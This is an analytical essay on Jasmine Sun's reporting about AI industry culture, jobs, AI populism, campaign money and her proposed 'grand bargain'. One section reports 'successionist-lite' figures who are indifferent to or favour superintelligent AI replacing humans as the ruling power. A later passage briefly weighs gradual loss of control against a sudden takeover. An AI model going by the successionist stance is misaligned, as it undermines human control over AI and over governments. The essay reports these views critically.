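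Determinism also makes it easier to justify the third motive she found, money. If the disruption is coming anyway, a person might as well profit from it. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that people fear there will be few chances to earn money later. They may find the work distasteful, he said, but "many people are just cogs in the machine".

Friends at the labs told Sun in February that events were moving too fast for them to deal with policy. She accepts that they sympathize with the people who will be hurt, donate money and say what they can, but they say much less in public. In her Times essay, she notes that industry sources who were alarmed about jobs in private "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". Some work for employers that restrict what they may say.

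### How seriously she takes the "permanent underclass"

People who fear falling into the underclass think they have only a few years left to build wealth before the rich can rent machines instead of hiring anyone. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old startup founder, described the feeling to Sun as a "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

Sun calls the phrase "permanent underclass" an "edgy joke" and "a meme and a hyperbole", and told Truex she isn't saying she believes in one. But she takes seriously that most people she knows in the industry expect AI to make society more unequal and harder to rise in, and that the joke affects where young people choose to work. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she writes that she has "no clue" how AI will change work in the very long term. She can imagine everyone employed as life coaches and party hosts, or the underclass coming true, but her firm worry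 is about the next few years.

City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* criticizes Sun's Times essay for inconsistency. Sun concedes that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass, and then "somewhat inexplicably", according to City Journal, calls a social underclass a policy choice and demands a plan for workers. She has a good answer, which is that a few million job losses in a few places can ruin lives even if the economy later creates other jobs. But she invited the misreading by opening with the claim that most people she knows in AI think "the median person is screwed", and only later saying that most experts reject the extreme version.

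Sun told Truex that the researchers could also be sincere but wrong. Many have only ever worked in software, which is unusually easy to automate. Programmers have published vast amounts of code for models to learn from, the information a programmer needs is mostly already on the computer, and anyone can check whether a program runs. Nursing and sales lack these advantages. She concludes that most people in the industry overestimate how quickly other jobs will be automated. This makes the answers to her question about the 17-year-old less reliable as a forecast, though they remain good evidence of what the people building AI think they are doing to others.

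### "Successionist-lite" views

People with the motives described so far assume that a good future is one that is good for humans. Sun has also met a smaller number of prominent figures in AI who do not. She calls their views "successionist-lite" because these figures are indifferent to AI replacing humans as the ruling power, or mildly in favor of it.

She gave 80,000 Hours two examples without naming either speaker. A man at a conference workshop complained that everyone there was worrying about what would happen to humans after AGI. His bigger worry was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" He meant humans, and he thought superintelligent machines deserved the future more. On a walk, another influential figure suggested to her that people without work might spend their days in headsets watching AI-made entertainment tailored to each of them, powerless but content. When she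 asked whether anyone would want that, he replied that he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what happened to humans next year.

Sun says successionist views are not common at the labs, but she thinks they still obstruct safety policy. In her view, people cannot agree on how to keep AI under control unless they first agree that humans should stay in control of their governments and that a society can decide which technologies it builds. Two private conversations are weak evidence for this, and she does not mention any proposal that successionists have blocked, though the founders of e/acc expressed a similar indifference in public.

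By Sun's account, determinism may be the bigger obstacle. Techno-determinists also deny that a society can choose which technologies it builds, and she finds them throughout the industry. A researcher who badly wants humans to stay in charge but thinks nobody can stop the race has as little reason to support a law against it as the man who was worried about the monkeys.

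## Whether she thinks the dispute is real, and where she stands

Sun never says outright whether accelerationists and safety advocates really disagree about AI or are mainly fighting over status. She treats their insults as tribal, but she thinks the dispute also involves real questions, and she answers several of them when interviewers press her.

### The tribal part and the real questions

The word "doomer", the ranking that puts doomers last and the habit of calling AI safety "woke" are all tribal, because none of them depends on how dangerous AI is. Sun also expects the party labels to become more fixed. In *AI Populism*, a May 2026 episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, she said Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be "the decels" in the 2028 election. Her reasons were political and didn't rest on the evidence on risk. She argued that AI most threatens the jobs of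 young, college-educated office workers, who tend to vote Democratic, and that Donald Trump's enthusiasm for AI had scared Republicans in Congress away from regulating it.

The public had not yet divided that way. In June, Sun told Truex that polls in Michigan found almost the same opposition to data centers in both parties. By September, however, *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026) described the Trump administration and its allies as stoking a culture war, while technology leaders disagreed about who should regulate advanced AI.

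One of the real questions is whether a society can steer technology at all. Sun disagrees with the techno-determinists, who think it cannot. Some of her best evidence comes from China, even though she found much the same determinism there as in San Francisco, and her relatives could hardly imagine resisting AI. She told 80,000 Hours that a Beijing court had ruled that AI was not valid grounds for firing a worker, and that an aunt at a state-owned company said its workers had been promised that AI would not lead to layoffs. These cases show that a government can steer how employers use a technology, but not the harder claim that it can stop anyone from building AGI.

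Sun also believes that humans should stay in control of their governments. This sets her apart from the few "successionist-lite" figures she has met, but less clearly from ordinary accelerationists. Many of them would agree with her but doubt that AI threatens that control.

She says more about who is hurt by disruption. In May she estimated that 5% or 10% of the American economy consists of jobs that are very easy to automate, such as copywriting and some accounting. She said factory automation created more jobs than it destroyed, but the new ones were in San Francisco and the people who needed them were in places like Buffalo. An accelerationist can therefore be right about the total number of jobs and still have no answer for the people in those places. In a note to her April essay, Sun describes a "nightmare" in which AI is good enough to cause economic havoc but not good enough to cure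 cancer or produce 10% growth.

Sun habitually checks with independent experts, and this leads her to accept AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons as serious risks. She does not do the same for extinction, the danger at the center of the dispute. That would be harder because independent experts disagree about it.

### Whether doomers share Silicon Valley's creed

Sun is inconsistent about how far apart the camps are. In *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, she describes a creed that all of Silicon Valley's tribes share but doomers do not. In the 2026 interview, she counts effective altruists among the tribes, alongside e/acc and the progress studies movement, and says many of the tribes believe in progress.

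Part of the difference arises because the glossary imitates investors and founders. But Sun did not say in the interview whether effective altruists are among the tribes that believe in progress. If they reject progress, the accelerationists are right that the dispute is between people who like technology and people who don't.

Sun's reporting suggests that many safety advocates also believe technology is usually beneficial. The worried researchers she interviewed hope AI will end disease. On Galaxy Brain she said that many early researchers entered the field because they feared superhuman AI and wanted to understand it well enough to stop it from killing everyone, which suggests they had some faith in science. If so, they disagree with accelerationists about whether AI is an exception to the usual benefits of technology, a much narrower dispute than the glossary implies. Evidence could in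 principle settle it.

### How AI populism differs from AI safety

By April 2026 Sun thought a larger fight over AI was overtaking the one between safety advocates and accelerationists. She wrote that the people who cared a lot about AI had mostly been those who knew a lot about it, but that this was no longer true. She expected that from then on, most people regulating or protesting against AI would be interested in how it affected causes they already cared about.

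She calls many of these newcomers AI populists. They think billionaires are pushing AI on an unwilling public to lay people off and surveil them. She told Truex she came up with the term because AI's supporters and critics always seemed to be talking past each other. For example, supporters of Waymo's driverless taxis, including Sun, point out that they are safer than human drivers. Opponents often do not dispute this but object to what the taxis do to drivers' livelihoods and to the power of the company that owns them.

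Safety advocates worry about the technology itself, such as how much computing power went into a model and whether its makers can control it. Populists distrust the owners, so the two groups would accept different remedies. Proof that AI systems will always obey their owners would relieve a safety advocate's greatest fear but might alarm a populist. Public ownership of the labs might please a populist but would do nothing about a system that nobody can control.

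Sun's category is very broad, including labor unions, environmentalists, opponents of corporate monopoly, defenders of states' rights and religious conservatives. She thinks politicians use AI to justify what they already wanted, as they once used China. For Bernie Sanders, she writes, AI is a new reason to tax billionaires. She drew the category from Washington advocates, and it may fit them better than it fits the people they speak for. The residents she met in Wisconsin and Michigan that summer were angry mainly at their local officials.

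### Money and people in Washington

In *my week with the AI populists*, Sun concluded that "all the money is on one side" and the people are on the other. She was referring to the $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political action committee that AI investors and executives set up to oppose candidates who favor strict regulation. She thought few Republicans in Congress would risk losing such donors or the president's support. A committee on the other side was smaller, and most of its supporters could not remember its name.

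People were concerned about data centers and children. Opponents of data centers had more than 60 bills in Virginia's legislature alone, six states had introduced moratoriums on building them, and at least ten had introduced or passed limits on companion chatbots for minors. Sun had not been inclined to feel bad about data centers, but she wrote that she "finally got the distaste" after spending a morning in Loudoun County, Virginia, where they loom over back gardens and surround a 300-year-old cemetery on three sides.

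When she returned in late March, the mood had shifted, and she saw a new OpenAI policy paper as one sign of this. In it, OpenAI suggested higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour working week, and criticized the concentration of wealth in firms like itself.

Sun told Bankless in May that Leading the Future's money was also backfiring. The committee had attacked Alex Bores, a New York candidate for Congress who had promoted state regulation of AI. She said he had been running third, advertised that AI billionaires hated him, and drew roughly level with the leader. She gave no polling figures and was speaking before the primary, so her account shows that the attacks did not stop his rise, but not that they caused it.

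Safety advocates fit neither half of her line about money and people. They have few voters, but their nonprofits can expect a share of the billions that Anthropic's staff have pledged. Her line describes campaign spending in early 2026 well, but it describes the wider dispute less accurately.

AI safety advocates lack voters, and they disagree about whether to seek them by allying with populists. Sun told 80,000 Hours that people around the Future of Life Institute favor alliances because unions and religious groups already have members, as well as friends in Congress. In February, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, held a roundtable on AI with Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders. Other advocates fear that popular anger will use up lawmakers' time on marginal issues. Sun found that worry "very compelling". She thought loud popular politics and careful technical lawmaking might coexist,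 but gave no example of a law that had come about that way.

### The forecast and the midterms

In April, Sun wrote that AI was becoming important to American voters faster than any other issue, and that politicians preparing for the 2026 midterms and the 2028 primaries would soon follow. She cited Blue Rose Research polling from February, which ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but first for growth. One of her Bankless hosts doubted that voters' anger about AI would last, since Senator Elizabeth Warren's campaign against cryptocurrency had never caught on with ordinary voters. Sun replied that AI is a far bigger part of the economy, that employers push people to use it, and that AI executives themselves confirm the critics' warnings.

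Events have mostly supported her view. In August, The Ezra Klein Show's *The A.I. Revolt Is Here* (2026) reported that New York's governor had imposed a one-year moratorium on building data centers and that more than 100 other state or local proposals were pending. After the November elections, a New York Times article said the results "showed widespread public animosity" toward AI and especially data centers. Novak (2026) quotes the passage in *The New York Times Doesn’t Understand AI’s Role in Suppressing Wages*, which criticizes the article for ignoring pay.

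However, a voter can loathe a nearby data center and still choose a candidate based on food prices. Sun allowed for this when she said AI would matter mainly through older concerns such as the cost of living. That is plausible, but it makes her forecast hard to refute, because almost any election result decided by the economy could count in its favor. A new ranking of voters' issues would be a better test, and the 2028 half of the forecast is still open.

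### Her own position

On her website, Sun says she does not belong to any camp, whether "AI critics, EA, pro-tech, whatever". Her funders have different sympathies. They include Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, which supports reporting on technology's effects on society, and Emergent Ventures, a grant program run by the economist Tyler Cowen, who champions economic growth. She also takes money from subscribers.

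She is nevertheless fairly open about her views. On Galaxy Brain she called herself a liberal, and she told Bankless that she is closer to a Democrat than a Republican and more pro-technology than anti-technology. She believes in growth and wants its benefits shared. She writes that Silicon Valley's "monomaniacal optimism" is her favorite thing about it. She opposes blanket bans on data centers or chatbots, even after her morning in Loudoun County. When her hosts described a New York bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, she called it stupid, because most people like asking chatbots for medical advice.

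Her view of existential risk is less clear. She said she probably would not build a technology she thought had a 10% chance of killing everybody, but she did not say that governments should stop other people from building it, or that she thinks AI carries such a risk. She told Bankless she guessed that Dario Amodei puts the chance of a terrible outcome at around 30%, and said she does not believe AI is that likely to kill everyone or leave the world a very bad place. Three weeks later she told 80,000 Hours that many of AI's risks are very serious. These statements are consistent if she mainly means risks short of extinction, but she has not given a figure of her own.

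### The grand bargain

Sun thinks accelerationist "steamrolling", meaning building as fast as possible and overriding objections, will fail. She draws on Carl Benedikt Frey's history of automation, *The Technology Trap*, which argues that people welcome inventions that let them do new things and resist those that replace them at work. Telescopes put few people out of work, but power looms ruined hand weavers, who fought the machines. She adds that people who can't afford lobbyists have other ways to escalate.

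The only peaceful way out, in her view, is a "grand bargain" that addresses the public's main fears and redistributes the gains from AI. A footnote in the April essay admits that she does not know what this would look like. In May she had some ingredients, though she warned that she was no policy expert:

- higher taxes on corporations and capital gains if AI companies come to dominate the economy
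- unemployment insurance for a year or two, instead of California's six months
- health coverage that suits freelancers and small businesses
- apprenticeships and paid public service
- a shorter working week if machines take over most tasks, so that many people work a little instead of a few people working a lot

She would not support a universal basic income now, but wants researchers to test such programs before anyone needs them.

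Her model is the twentieth-century American factory, where unions negotiated with employers who were bringing in machines and tied wages to the higher output. Most office workers have no union today, so she wants some other "bargaining table". But in the same interview she described laid-off factory workers who never retrained, often became addicted to opioids and contributed to the resentment behind Trump. The bargains may have helped only the workers who kept their jobs, which would make her model weakest for those who lose them, the people she most wants to protect.

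Qureshi also asked why benefits would win over populists who oppose AI however useful it is. Sun answered that their distrust comes from economic inequality, so the public would have to receive a visible share of the wealth. She half joked about a check in the mail marked "Trump x OpenAI". But when a Bankless host suggested that anger about inequality is really about power, she agreed, and said people dislike basic income because it would make them dependent on whoever pays it. A check from OpenAI would create the same dependence. The bargaining table is the more promising half of her idea because it would give people some say, but she has not worked out who would take part.

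Safety advocates have an even stronger reason to be dissatisfied, because dividing the profits more fairly would not make an uncontrollable system any safer. Her bargain could settle the populists' dispute with the industry without resolving the safety advocates' dispute with it.

### Does she judge the arguments?

Explaining a belief by the culture around it does not show whether the belief is true. Marc Andreessen called the permanent underclass a crazy idea after her Times essay appeared, and Sun told Truex that she was "mostly characterizing the belief". That is a fair defense for a reporter, but it means her readers can learn why founders despise doomers and why researchers fear AI without learning which group is right.

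She goes further on jobs. Andreessen argues, like his colleague David George, that cheaper goods lead to more work. Sun pointed out to Bankless that this assumes humans will do the extra work, and that it would no longer hold if AI could replace people completely. She also rejected Amodei's forecast, because most jobs are much harder to automate than programming. She remarked that Andreessen invests in companies that promise to replace workers, which is a reason to distrust him but doesn't answer his argument.

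She has done much less of this for extinction. Her fullest attempt was on Galaxy Brain in February, when she said AI would spread "quickly, but also, you know, incrementally". She thought trying to date the arrival of AGI was a distraction, and said ChatGPT was "not escaping its cage". This counts against a machine taking over almost overnight, but not against a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses is also little evidence of what a lab's most capable model could do inside the lab. By June she was saying that Anthropic's Mythos model had made policy experts much more worried about existential risk, but she did not say whether it had changed her own mind.

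The suspicion that Sun privately favors one side, despite refusing to join a camp, is only partly fair. Many of her friends work in technology, and she says the trust this brings makes her portrayals more nuanced, though it could also make her gentler. But insiders do not treat her as one of their own. At an AI conference in Berkeley, the organizers put her press badge on a screen to warn people that a journalist was present. She also states her politics freely when asked.

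Her choice of what to investigate shows more about where she leans. She spent months on workers' prospects and has published nothing comparable on whether anyone can control a superhuman machine. That fits someone who expects trouble over jobs in the next few years and doubts that such a machine will cause a catastrophe. A reader who thinks a catastrophe is likely will find that she has explained the people on both sides but mostly passed over their central disagreement.
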